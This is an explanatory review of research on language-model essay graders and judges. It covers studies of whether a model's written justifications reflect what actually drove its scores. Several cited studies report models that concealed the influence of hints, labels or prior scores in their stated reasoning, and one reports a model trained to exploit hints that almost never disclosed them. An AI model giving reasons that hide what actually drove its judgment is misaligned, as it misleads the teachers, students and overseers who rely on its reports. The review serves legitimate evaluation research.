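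To test whether a model acknowledges the influence of the earlier rater's note, researchers could have it grade a large set of essays, pick 200 that it scored 4, and have it grade those again with the note attached. Suppose 80 now get a 5, and 12 of those 80 justifications mention the earlier rater, a rate of 15%. Models don't always give the same score twice, so the researchers also have the model regrade the 200 essays without the note, and 20 get a 5. The note therefore accounts for only about 60 of the 80 changes, so the true rate of acknowledgment could be as high as 12 in 60, or 20%.

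Whoever runs the test also has to decide what counts as acknowledging the note, since a justification like "An earlier rater gave this a 5, but I scored it independently" mentions the note but denies its influence. The test can expose an unfaithful justification, but a model could pass by always reporting the note and still be wrong about whether grammar or argument accounted for the rest of the score.

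*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) made the test well known. It tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both since replaced, on reasoning questions. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the correct answer to every worked example was option A. These cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36%, and the models' step-by-step explanations justified the wrong answers without mentioning the cues.

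Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so length doesn't indicate that the hint was included. When further training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

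*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated this design with 12 open-weight reasoning models, most of them newer. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of the six hints, and a hint changed the answer 10,276 times. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Of the six hints, a user's suggested answer is probably the most like an earlier rater's score, and the models acknowledged it 53.9% of the time.

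These rates depend on the classification method. When Young classified the same cases in three ways, the overall rate varied by 12.9 percentage points, and two of the methods hardly agreed beyond chance on suggested answers.

A keyword search found acknowledgments of the influence in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress mentioning it in the answer. Part of the gap may exist simply because an answer is much shorter than the reasoning and leaves out most of it. A student normally sees only the final answer.

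All of these questions had one correct option, so applying the rates to essays is an extrapolation. Unmentioned influence may be even more common in grading, because a note that moves an essay from 4 to 5 requires only slightly warmer praise, while a hint that changes an answer from B to C requires the model to defend a different claim. But an earlier rater's score is real evidence about an essay, so a model might cite it openly.

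### Cues given to graders

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran the test on six model judges from 2025 or earlier. The judges compared pairs of answers to factual questions and pairs of short stories, 100 pairs of each. The researchers added invented labels, such as "written recently (in 2025)" for one text and "written a long time ago (in 1950)" for the other, and then swapped them. If a judge picks the first story 70% of the time when it has the "new" label and 40% when it has the "old" one, the shift is 30 points. The table shows some of the results:

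| Judge | Texts | Label | Shift (points) | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Stories | New or old | 16 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | New or old | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | Stories | Educated or uneducated author | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B | Factual answers | New or old | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3 235B | Factual answers | Black or white author | −3 | 46% |

Claude 3 Haiku's choice of story depended heavily on the date label, but it never mentioned the label in its reasons. Qwen3 often mentioned ethnicity labels, even though they had almost no effect on its choices. Marioriyad and colleagues found that gender labels had no consistent effect on any judge and that no judge mentioned them in its reasons.

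The judges had to name the winner before giving a reason, so the reasons couldn't have caused the verdicts. The mention rates also cover all verdicts, including those the labels didn't change, so the middling rates are hard to interpret. But a rate of 0% means that the judge never mentioned the label, even when the label changed the verdict.

The study most similar to the example of the note on the essay looked at earlier scores. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models use a rubric to score 20 texts from 0 to 5. GPT-5.2 had written the texts, which included summaries, stories and code reviews. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a "prior score", which the researchers had picked at random from scores below 4.

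Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw a prior score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while those of Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed. The prompts with a prior score also gave an attempt number, so some of the drop may come from presenting the text as a revision. On one story, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 without a prior score to 4.36 with one. Its scores with a prior score nearly always began with a 4, whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. The model may have been responding to the sign that the text had already failed once, in which case a high prior score, such as 5, might have a different effect, but the researchers didn't test any high scores.

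Having the model reason first didn't reliably reduce the influence of earlier scores or labels. When GPT-4.1 had to analyse a summary criterion by criterion before scoring it, the earlier scores lowered its score by 0.63 points, compared with 0.43 without the analysis. In another test, GPT-4.1 sorted campaign messages into three categories, with or without a wrong earlier label. The label lowered its accuracy by 7.8 percentage points when it didn't reason first and 5.5 when it did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models wrote a rationale with every score, but Kapetanovic and colleagues don't report how often these mentioned the prior score. Their results therefore show that earlier scores influence model judges, but not whether the models disclose this influence in their justifications.

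### Changing the reasoning

Another kind of test changes the model's written reasoning while keeping the essay the same. Suppose a model reasons that the writer "answers an objection about parents' jobs" and then gives the essay a 4. Researchers can delete that sentence, or change it to "ignores objections", and have the model score the essay again using the edited reasoning. If the score falls to 3, the sentence had an effect. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a version for medical questions that removes one step at a time and counts a step as causal only if the answer changes.

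Deleting a step can miss its influence if later sentences repeat the point. *LIFT* (2025) therefore replaces one step, has the model rewrite everything after it, and compares how likely the original answer *a* is under the old reasoning **r** and the new reasoning **r**′:

$$s = \log p(a \mid \mathbf{r}) - \log p(a \mid \mathbf{r}')$$

If the probability of a 4 drops from 0.8 to 0.2, *s* is log 4, or about 1.39. A value near 0 means the step made no difference. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut short, corrupted and reworded the reasoning of Claude models, and found that the reasoning's effect on the answer varied a lot from task to task.

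Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tried this on grading. Twelve open-weight models, from 2025 or earlier, marked 1,233 chemistry answers by filling in a checklist of six to eight true-or-false items and then giving the total score. If the checklist was right, the researchers flipped an item; if it was wrong, they swapped in the correct checklist. Each item was worth a fixed number of points, so there was only one correct new score. The table shows how often a model's score matched its own checklist, and how often it matched both that checklist and the changed one:

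| Model | Matched its own checklist | Matched both |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 58% | 22% |
| Qwen3 4B | 92% | 68% |
| Qwen3 32B | 85% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 64% |
| Qwen3 235B | 83% | 70% |

Qwen3 4B looks the most faithful when we only compare scores with checklists, but in about a quarter of the cases where the two matched, its score no longer matched once the checklist changed. The models' scores also followed changes that introduced a mistake more often than changes that corrected one, so a teacher who corrects a wrong checklist item can't count on the model to correct the score.

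Much of the gap between the two columns came from arithmetic errors. When the model passed its checklist to a tool that added up the points, the gap fell to two percentage points or less for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. With the tool, the score depends on the checklist by design, but the model still fills in the checklist and might tick "explains the change in energy" because the answer is long.

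Editing a model's reasons to see whether the score changes isn't enough to test whether those reasons are faithful. The note on the essay might lead the model to write glowing reasons, which might then lead it to give a 5. Editing the reasons would change the score, so they would pass the test, but they would still be unfaithful because they never mention the note.

Researchers could also swap in a complete justification from another essay, or one written to support a score of 2. If the score changes to match, the model is easily influenced by the text it is given, but this doesn't show that its own justifications are faithful. An unchanged score could mean that the model correctly ignored a justification that plainly didn't match the essay.

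### Does scoring an essay require written reasoning?

Some researchers think these tests make written reasoning look less useful than it is. Baker and colleagues, whom Young cites, argue that an observer can learn a lot about a model's behaviour from its reasoning, even if the reasoning isn't a perfect record of what produced that behaviour. The argument is strongest for tasks that a model can't do without writing out the steps. If it can't multiply two long numbers without them, for example, the steps have to contain much of the real calculation.

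Somov and colleagues found some support for this in their other tasks. Their models could usually judge a factual claim correctly without a checklist, and their verdicts often stayed the same when the researchers changed the checklist. The larger models did better at following a changed checklist in chemistry grading, where the score was the sum of the items.

Giving an essay one overall score seems closer to judging the factual claim. Uto's fine-tuned BERT model writes no text and agrees with human raters about as well as they agree with each other. For Mistral 7B, Stahl and colleagues report a QWK of 0.529 when it gives only a score and 0.533 when it writes an explanation first. In a 2025 study by Yoshida, cited in Frohn's *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), two small OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, scored TOEFL essays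 less accurately than GPT-4o mini, which doesn't reason before answering.

Huang and colleagues found signs that models form a judgment of an essay before writing anything. They recorded the internal activity of 25 small models just before the score would appear, and trained a simple formula to predict the human score from it. On the longest essays, the formula explained an average of 77% of the variation in human scores, using the best layer of each model. They point out that a model doesn't necessarily use the information researchers can read from it.

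Reasoning has had mixed effects in other kinds of grading. Frohn had 2026 models from OpenAI and Google check 900 short conversations about mathematics against a list of criteria. GPT-5.4's agreement with human raters, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.701 without reasoning to 0.760 with a little, but GPT-5.4 Mini did about as well without reasoning (0.756) as with a lot (0.763). In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), more reasoning raised agreement between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and the reference grades from 72% to 84%. Checking a proof means following each step, so reasoning plausibly matters more there than in forming an overall impression of an essay.

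Reasoning also doesn't necessarily correct a poor first judgment. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B, weigh sources. Sources with impossible statistics influenced the models about as much as sources with valid ones, whether or not the models reasoned first. Grading is a different task, but reasoning could similarly fail to correct a model that gives essays higher scores for rare words.

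Most of the evidence on essays comes from small or older models. Comparisons of answers with and without written reasoning also tend to be flawed, because the model can still reason in writing when researchers ask only for an answer. Ariel and colleagues found that nothing prevented this in 16 of 20 published comparisons. For the most accurate of the 36 models they tested, reasoning added 2.7 percentage points over answers given on request, but 16.0 over answers the model was forced to give immediately. Essay scoring may therefore depend on written reasoning more than Stahl and colleagues' figures suggest. Testing this would require forcing a current model to give its score immediately, which is no longer possible with flagship models.

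## Can prompting or training bring a model's reasons into line with the rubric?

A school that distrusts a model's reasons can give the model a fuller rubric, make it score each criterion separately, supply it with approved facts, or train it on written justifications. Researchers have mostly judged these methods by whether the scores improve. Fewer have checked the reasons the model states, and hardly any have checked which reasons determine its scores.

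### Fuller rubrics and model answers

In *GradeLegal*, Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) tested fuller prompts on German law exams, which graders mark from 0 to 18. They used 27 models from 2025 or earlier and one case each from public and criminal law. For the public law case, 16 students had five hours to write about a city's ban on feeding pigeons. For the criminal law case, 71 students wrote take-home answers about a driver who had altered an inspection sticker and obstructed another car, and these answers were about four times as long as the public law ones.

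The simplest prompt contained the case, the student's answer and the grading scale. The others added instructions for graders, together with a rubric, the instructor's model answer, or both. The table shows agreement with the human grades (QWK) for four of the models:

| Model | Exam | Scale only | Rubric | Model answer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Public law | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
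| | Criminal law | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Public law | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| | Criminal law | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Public law | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| | Criminal law | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.1 | Public law | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| | Criminal law | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

On average, the rubric helped more than the model answer, although the model answer was more detailed. Al Zubaer and colleagues think the models needed the point value of each part of an answer. GPT-5.1 got worse with more information, but its successor, GPT-5.2, improved from 0.36 to 0.87 in public law.

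GPT-5's agreement score of 0.91 matches the agreement between human graders who used the same rubric. But the score is imprecise because it comes from only 16 answers. An ordinary correlation of 0.91 from that many answers would have a 95% interval of 0.76 to 0.97. GPT-5's grades also differed by two or more points from the instructor's on a third of the public law answers, and from the graders' on 58% of the criminal law answers.

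Al Zubaer and colleagues cite two other studies with similar gains. Cope and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 grade 205 answers from US law schools, and its correlation with the professors' grades was at most 0.80 without guidance and 0.93 with a detailed rubric. Huang and Wilson (2025) found that more context raised QWK by an average of 0.27 for essays by US pupils in grades 3 and 4. Expert rules also helped Mixtral score science answers.

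All these results are about scores, so they don't directly show whether the German rubric made GPT-5 look for different things or only changed how it turned the same impression into a grade. The pattern was broadly the same for Pearson correlation, which stays the same if every grade shifts by the same amount, so the rubric probably changed how the models ranked the answers. But a model could also rank answers better just by checking whether they name the legal provisions in the rubric. To rule that out, someone would have to keep the provisions in an answer, break the reasoning that connects them, and see whether the grade falls.

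Xie, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Grade Like a Human*, had a language model revise the rubric. People scored a small sample of student answers and explained each score, the model rewrote the rubric to fit, and the process was repeated with a new sample. On one question from a course on operating systems, a finer rubric written in advance raised the correlation with human scores from 0.46 to 0.74, and revising it added 0.02. On another question, the correlation was 0.15 with the finer rubric and 0.37 after revision.

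Revising the rubric brings it closer to how the human scorers grade, and also brings the model closer to the rubric. If the scorers reward length, the revised rubric may reward it too, perhaps under a more acceptable name such as "thoroughness". Someone responsible for the exam should therefore read the revised rubric before anyone grades with it.

### Scoring each criterion separately

A prompt can also tell the model to take the criteria one at a time, quote the relevant passage for each, and award points. Software then adds up the points.

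It isn't clear that this improves scores. Strecker and colleagues had earlier studied the same 16 public law answers, and got the smallest errors when Gemini 2.5 Pro graded in fine steps along the model answer. Al Zubaer and colleagues calculated that the best QWK from that study was 0.764, but in their own study the same model reached 0.88 by grading each answer as a whole. *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* describes a 2024 method by Lee and colleagues in which a model collected evidence from the essay for each trait before scoring it. The method's scores were much less accurate than those of networks trained on human scores.

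The better argument for the method is that anyone can trace the total. Suppose a rubric gives up to three points each for the claim, its support, the reply to objections, and language. The essay about a later school start gets 3, 2, 2 and 3. If the student asks why she got 10 out of 12, the teacher can show her that she lost one point for support and one for the reply to objections. Using software to add the points also prevents most of the arithmetic errors that Somov and colleagues found in chemistry grading.

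But the rule for adding points doesn't control how the model awards them. Suppose cleaner grammar earns an essay one more point for language and also raises the model's scores on each of the other three criteria by 0.3 points. The total rises by 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 points, almost twice the increase the rubric calls for. The extra 0.9 points appear under claim, support and reply to objections, so the breakdown shows them as credit for argument even though they came from grammar.

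Quotations help only partly, because a simple program can confirm that the quoted words are in the essay but not that they support the judgment. In an example from *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring*, Llama 3.1 70B explains a low language score by listing grammatical errors, but one of the listed phrases, "if the shell broke, the dirigible could hurt many people", contains no error. Even when a quotation does support the judgment, it may have had no effect on the score.

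Separate scores make the counterfactual test more informative. If an editor damages only the grammar of an essay, the language score should fall and the other three should stay about the same. A drop in the support score would show that the grammar errors had affected it too, which can't be seen from the total alone.

### Grounding feedback in approved facts

Xu and Corter (2026), in *Graph RAG for Automated Short Answer Grading with Feedback*, tried to show what each feedback comment was based on. They used short answers from a university course on communication networks. GPT-4o mini first broke the reference answers and earlier graded answers into small linked facts, such as which concept an answer needs and which mistake loses points. For each new answer, software retrieved the most relevant facts and those linked to them. GPT-4o, instructed to use only these facts, then scored the answer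 and wrote feedback.

A teacher can look up the facts behind a comment, which is harder when the software retrieves whole passages. But the scores were no better. On new answers to familiar questions, their correlation with human scores was 0.74, compared with 0.73 for GPT-4o with whole passages. On new questions, the correlation was 0.79 for both systems.

Xu and Corter also measured what share of the concepts missing from a student's answer the feedback pointed out. GPT-4o pointed out 13% when given linked facts and 12% when given whole passages, while the human comments pointed out only 4%. But GPT-4o's comments were almost four times as long as the human ones. When the prompt limited them to 50 words, the share fell to 8%.

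The researchers call the facts instructor-curated. The source material came from the course, but a model extracted the facts automatically, and an instructor would need to check them before they could accurately be called "approved". The links also show only which facts GPT-4o was given. If removing or reversing a fact left the score unchanged, that fact wasn't a reason for the score, even if the feedback cited it prominently. Xu and Corter don't report such a test.

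### Training on justifications

Unlike prompting, training changes the model itself and can teach it to write different reasons. Jiazheng Li and colleagues did this for science answers in 2024, in *Calibrating LLMs with Preference Optimization on Thought Trees*. A language model judged which rubric elements an answer contained, and the different possible judgments formed the branches of a tree. Each path through the tree led to a score, and the model summarised the path as a justification. The researchers trained a model on these justifications, then used pairs of them to train it to prefer justifications from paths that reached the human score over those from paths that didn't.

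Agreement (QWK) was 38% higher than in earlier work on scoring with justifications, and human and model evaluators both rated the justifications as better. These results are evidence about scores and stated reasons. But the preference labels come from the scores, and a score can match the human's even when the model credits the wrong elements. If a rubric has four elements worth a point each and an answer earns 2, six pairs of elements give the human score, but five of them include at least one wrong element.

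In the group's next paper, *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) acknowledge part of this difficulty. They write that preference training often doesn't make clear why one piece of reasoning is better than another, and that models can't reliably detect subtle reasoning errors in this kind of scoring. They add that having models criticise their own work tends to produce superficial comments that can make the scores worse.

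*Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* applied a simpler kind of training to ASAP essays:

1. Llama 3.1 70B wrote its one-sentence explanations of the human trait scores. For a short story about patience with 2 out of 6 for organization, it wrote that the story jumped abruptly and had no clear conclusion.
2. The researchers split these into separate examples, one for each trait of each essay.
3. They trained T5, a network of 770 million parameters, to produce the trait's name, the human score and Llama's sentence, in that order.
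4. T5 then graded new essays without any help from Llama.

Learning to write explanations raised T5's QWK from 0.664 to 0.711, but an existing system that predicted all the trait scores together, without explanations, reached 0.700, so most of the gain made up for a weak starting point. The gain was 0.065 for organization and 0.038 for conventions. In a smaller test where T5 had to produce every score and explanation in one pass, its QWK was 0.454.

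The only systematic checks on the explanations came from other models. GPT-4o compared 1,000 of T5's explanations with Llama's and rated T5's at least as accurate in 66.7% of cases. It rated both poor in 9.2%, so at least that share of T5's were poor by its standard. No teacher marked the explanations, and the researchers didn't edit essays to see which changes affected the scores.

A deeper problem with the training data is that the human raters left scores but no reasons, so the reasons Llama wrote for those scores are guesses. If a rater gave short essays low marks for organization because they were short, Llama would probably write that such an essay lacks a clear structure, and T5 would learn to give short essays a low score followed by that sentence. The scores would match the rater's, but the written reasons would be wrong.

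Chu, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Rationale Behind Essay Scores*, put the explanations before the score instead. GPT or Llama wrote comments on an essay, and a smaller network then scored the essay using both the text and the comments. When given only the comments, most of the networks kept more than 80% of the agreement with human scores that they reached from the essays alone, but one, Pegasus, kept only 40% to 50%. The comments evidently contain much of the information needed to predict a score. That may be because they identify the right strengths and weaknesses, or because phrases such as "limited" and "frequent errors" signal a low score whatever they refer to.

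Human comments aren't a complete solution either. Xu and Corter compared their system with another T5 model, trained on scored answers from the same course. On new answers, this T5 model's feedback was closer to the human comments than GPT-4o's was (0.94 against 0.86 on BERTScore). But the model gave most answers full marks, and its scores correlated with human scores at only 0.22.

Having people mark the justifications and training on those marks is more promising. *RGDT-Bench* (2026) did this for decisions that follow written rules, but not for essay grades. It trained three versions of Qwen3.5-9B as evaluators, then tested how often each rated a complete justification above an incomplete one. An evaluator trained only on whether decisions were correct did 6.9 percentage points worse than one trained on whether justifications were complete, although both saw the full reasoning. When every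 decision was correct, the gap grew to 10.4 points. Essay graders need help with the same kind of case, where the score is right but the justification isn't. An evaluator like this still assesses only what a model wrote, so it can't show whether the written reasons produced the decision.

### Better agreement, same reasons

Some remedies improve agreement without touching the reasons at all. Suppose the model in the worked example is also a point too harsh. With the two traits correlated at 0.7, its QWK with the human rater is about 0.57. A school can measure the gap on some human-scored essays and add the point back, which raises QWK to about 0.88. More generally, a correction can shift and stretch the scores:

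$$S' = a + b\,(0.2C + 0.8L)$$

Whatever values the school chooses for *a* and *b*, language still counts four times as much as content. The justifications don't change either, so a comment written for a 3 now accompanies a 4.

Real corrections work similarly. When Xu and Corter told GPT-4o to score in steps of 0.25, as the human graders usually did, exact matches rose by 75% while the correlation stayed at about 0.8. In the criminal law exam, Al Zubaer and colleagues took the lowest grade from three smaller models, without changing how any of them assessed the answers. QWK rose to 0.49, from 0.34 for the best single model. Taking the middle grade gave only 0.37, so most of the gain probably came from offsetting the models' leniency.

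In *Modeling and Analyzing Scorer Preferences in Short-Answer Math Questions*, Zhang, Heffernan and Lan (2023) improved accuracy by modelling each human scorer's preferences and tendencies. If one teacher is harsher than another, a system given the scorer's identity can match both teachers' scores more closely without interpreting the answers any better.

Fine-tuning on scores can go further, because it can change which features a network uses. But it rewards any feature that predicts the scores. Suppose a network can judge language but not content, and trains on a rater who scores 0.8*C* + 0.2*L*. Its correlation with that rater can still reach

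$$r = \frac{0.8\rho + 0.2}{\sqrt{0.68 + 0.32\rho}} = \frac{0.76}{\sqrt{0.904}} \approx 0.80$$

when the traits correlate at ρ = 0.7. Learning to judge content would improve its predictions, but mainly on essays whose content and language differ in quality, and the rater's random errors make that improvement harder to learn. This doesn't mean that fine-tuning always makes a model insensitive to the rubric. GPT-3.5 mostly kept its response to shuffled sentences, but one of its fine-tuned versions lost it with no warning from QWK.

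### A check before use

Williamson and colleagues' standards already cover more than agreement. An exam board could add three tests for a language model, run on essays that were not used to write the prompt or train the model. The hours below are estimates that allow a trained person three minutes to score an essay, five to read one and mark the model's justification for its score, and ten to make an altered copy.

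| Test | Material | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Marked justifications | 200 ordinary essays, two markers each | 33 hours |
| Altered essays | 50 of those essays, four altered copies of each | 53 hours |
| Atypical essays | 50 essays that are strong on one trait and weak on another | 30 to 53 hours |

The people who mark the model's justifications shouldn't see its scores. They record whether each statement is true of the essay, whether the rubric allows it as a reason, and whether the justification leaves out something important. Matching the justifications to the scores afterwards gives the number of right scores with wrong justifications. If the markers reject 10% of the justifications, the 95% margin of sampling error is about four percentage points either way. The markers' own mistakes could add more error, so a third person should settle their disagreements.

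Each essay has four altered copies. One has a weaker argument, another has worse grammar, a third is longer but says nothing new, and the last has harmless changes of wording. Making the copies takes 33 hours. It takes another 20 hours for two people who haven't seen the originals to score all the copies, which shows how much each change should matter. The model's justifications for the copies are also worth reading, because if its score drops when the grammar gets worse but it cites the argument, the stated reason is wrong.

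If atypical essays are as rare as in the worked example, about one in 19, the board may have to read 950 to find 50. That would take about 48 hours, unless the board already has trait scores to search. Teachers could instead write 50 in about 25 hours, at half an hour each, though real students may write differently. Scoring the 50 essays twice adds five hours. The essays should represent the kinds of student the board worries about, such as recent immigrants with good arguments and weak English.

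Running the model costs very little by comparison. Al Zubaer and colleagues spent about $280 on the ten models they ran through a paid service, or roughly three cents per law answer graded. At that price, grading all 450 texts three times would cost about $40, although a newer model that reasons at length could cost more.

A teacher with one class can't spend 120 hours on this, but in a little over three hours she could take ten essays and make two copies of each, one with broken grammar and one with the argument removed. Ten essays will reveal only large effects, but a model that deducts more marks for the broken grammar than for the missing argument is unsuitable for marking arguments. She should repeat the test whenever the model changes, since the rubric that helped GPT-5 made GPT-5.1 worse.

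## What does this mean for trusting language models as judges of other work?

A model judge is a language model that scores or compares pieces of work, much of it now written by other language models. In a benchmark, a judge scores answers from many models so that people can rank the models. A judge can also pick the best of several drafts before a user sees any of them. In training, a judge's score can serve as the reward that the model being trained learns to increase. Researchers call a judge in this role a reward model.

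They mostly validate judges as they validate essay graders, by measuring how often the judge agrees with people.

### Agreement in a finance exam and in law

In *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale*, Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues (2025) had 23 models answer 43 essay questions from a mock CFA Level III exam, the last of three exams for investment professionals. A certified human grader and GPT-4.1 each marked all 989 answers. The two graders gave the same mark to 70.4% of the answers, and the human's totals were on average 5.6 points higher out of 100.

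The questions were worth only about 3.5 marks each, so some of the matches are luck. No second human marked the answers to show how often people agree. The researchers suspect that GPT-4.1 was harsher because the prompt told it to be "strict" and because the reference answers were shorter than the models' answers. They didn't compare the two graders' reasons.

Severity doesn't explain all of the disagreement. GPT-4.1 ranked OpenAI's o4-mini first and Gemini 2.5 Pro fourth, while the human ranked Gemini first and o4-mini third. But the two graders' totals for all 23 models correlate at more than 0.9, so either grader would have done for a rough ranking. GPT-4.1 didn't favour itself. The two graders differed most on its own answers, which it gave 54.4 points and the human gave 68.5.

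German examination law sets a stricter standard. It requires examiners to give the main reasons for a grade and forbids them to mark a defensible solution wrong because it differs from the model answer. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of automatic graders of written legal answers up to October 2026, therefore asks graders to apply a stated standard and justify the result. Nagl treats agreement with human scores as evidence of validity, not proof. A rubric written for the particular task raised agreement most, but no study had tested whether a grader credits a defensible alternative solution or penalises one mistake again in the steps that follow from it.

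Some of the agreement figures also make the judges look better than they are. In one study of legal research that Nagl covers, language-model judges agreed with the majority view of three attorneys at a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73, while the attorneys agreed with one another at 0.64. The judges' figure is higher partly because a majority view is less noisy than one attorney's.

A model judge can make large errors even with a good rubric. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), an expert committee gave three model-written judgments from the qualifying exam for Poland's procurement appeals board 37, 30 and 8 points out of 100, failing all three. According to Nagl, a model judge that had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave them 85 to 90.

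### Marking the verdict and the justification separately

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used about 1,000 pairs of answers. For each pair, experts had chosen the better answer and explained why, and GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points. Nineteen models then judged the same pairs, each listing its five main reasons before its verdict. Another model matched these reasons one to one with the experts' points. A judge that finds three of an expert's four points scores 75% on that pair, and a judge's rationale consistency is its average score over all pairs.

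In one pair, a user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The experts preferred answer B. Answer A left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, although B also missed something the user had asked for. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. The larger model, o3, checked the length and found three of the experts' four points, while o3-mini found none. It favored B for its emoji and its heading, "Under 100 Characters", without checking whether the heading was true.

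Over the whole set, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best models reached only about 0.4 on this measure. That figure is hard to interpret because the study doesn't report how many of one expert's points a second expert would make. The researchers call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but comparing stated reasons can't reveal an intention to deceive.

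*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a correct verdict came with a flawed justification. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a reward model with 7 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Pro also checked the justifications, by comparing each with a human one. This method was wrong on about 8% of 49 cases the researchers had labelled themselves. If it has that same error rate for both sound and flawed justifications, the true rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro is about 21% rather than 26%.

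In mathematics, the same models hardly ever reached a right answer by bad reasoning. A model choosing between two answers will be right half the time by guessing, but a mathematical answer is harder to guess because it can take many values.

A reader can't count on a judge's justification to expose a wrong verdict. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), annotators chose between answers in 2,205 pairs, in seven languages, and explained their choices. Twelve language-model judges from 2025 or earlier did the same. People then read a sample of the judges' justifications without seeing the answers and said which answer each one favoured. When the judge's verdict was wrong, the justification clearly supported that verdict 87% of the time and the right one 2%. Justifications for wrong verdicts covered less of the human reasoning, but a user with no human explanation to compare them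 with wouldn't notice.

### Length, sources and polish

Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve judges, and ten chose the longer answer more often than people did. On average, the judges chose it in 64.9% of comparisons and people in 60.2%. For overall quality, judges and people showed no real difference when the answers were of similar length, but a gap of 9 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. Longer answers may also contain more, so this doesn't test the effect of length alone.

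Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, held the content steady. They planted an error in one of two answers, then either polished the style of both or padded the faulty one to about twice its length. The table shows how often a judge was right about both the plain pair and the altered one, on 245 pairs that had fooled at least one of the seven judges:

| Judge | Plain and polished | Plain and padded |
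|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85% | 85% |

Llama must have judged at least 74% of the plain pairs correctly, so padding alone turned more than half of its right verdicts into wrong ones. Padding had no such effect on Claude. On a separate set of 139 hard pairs, Claude was the most accurate of the seven judges, at 76% to Llama's 68%. But on the 30 pairs where the planted error was a missing qualification, Claude was right only 37% of the time and Llama 57%. With so few pairs, that gap is uncertain.

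Newer judges also respond to presentation. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), GPT-5.5 compared several versions of an answer. The full answer had a win rate of 98% with citations and 67% without them. Under a different judging protocol, both had a win rate of 83%. Citations can improve an answer, so whether the first result is a fault depends on what the judge is supposed to measure.

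*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) compared sections of academic papers written by human experts with versions written by GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. Judges preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. With a standard rubric, they preferred it every time. Rubrics tuned on expert writing reversed this preference on new papers. However, the test assumes that the experts' writing was better, and the tuned rubrics may partly reward text for looking human.

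Adding more judges may not help, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. The five best judges in Mikhailov and colleagues' study agreed with one another more (a kappa of 0.46) than with people (0.28), and their majority vote did slightly worse than the best single judge. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found a wider gap on human rights cases. Three judges agreed with one another more (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41) than three people did (0.09), and each judge's scores correlated with the people's average at 0.16 to 0.33. But that average is mostly noise, because the three people agreed so little. If 0.09 is the reliability of one person's score, even a perfect judge would correlate with the average at only about 0.48.

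### Picking the best of 16 drafts

Suppose a model writes 16 drafts for one task, and their content (*C*) and language (*L*) vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. A judge scores each draft as 0.2*C* + 0.8*L*, using the model's weights from the earlier worked example, and the user gets the highest-scoring draft.

The best of 16 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The judge's scores have a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 0.8²), or 0.825, so the winner's content is on average

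$$\frac{0.2}{0.825} \times 1.77 = 0.43$$

above that of a typical draft. With the human's weights it would be 1.71:

| Judge's score | Gain in content | Gain in language | Gain in the human's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2*C* + 0.8*L* | 0.43 | 1.71 | 0.69 |
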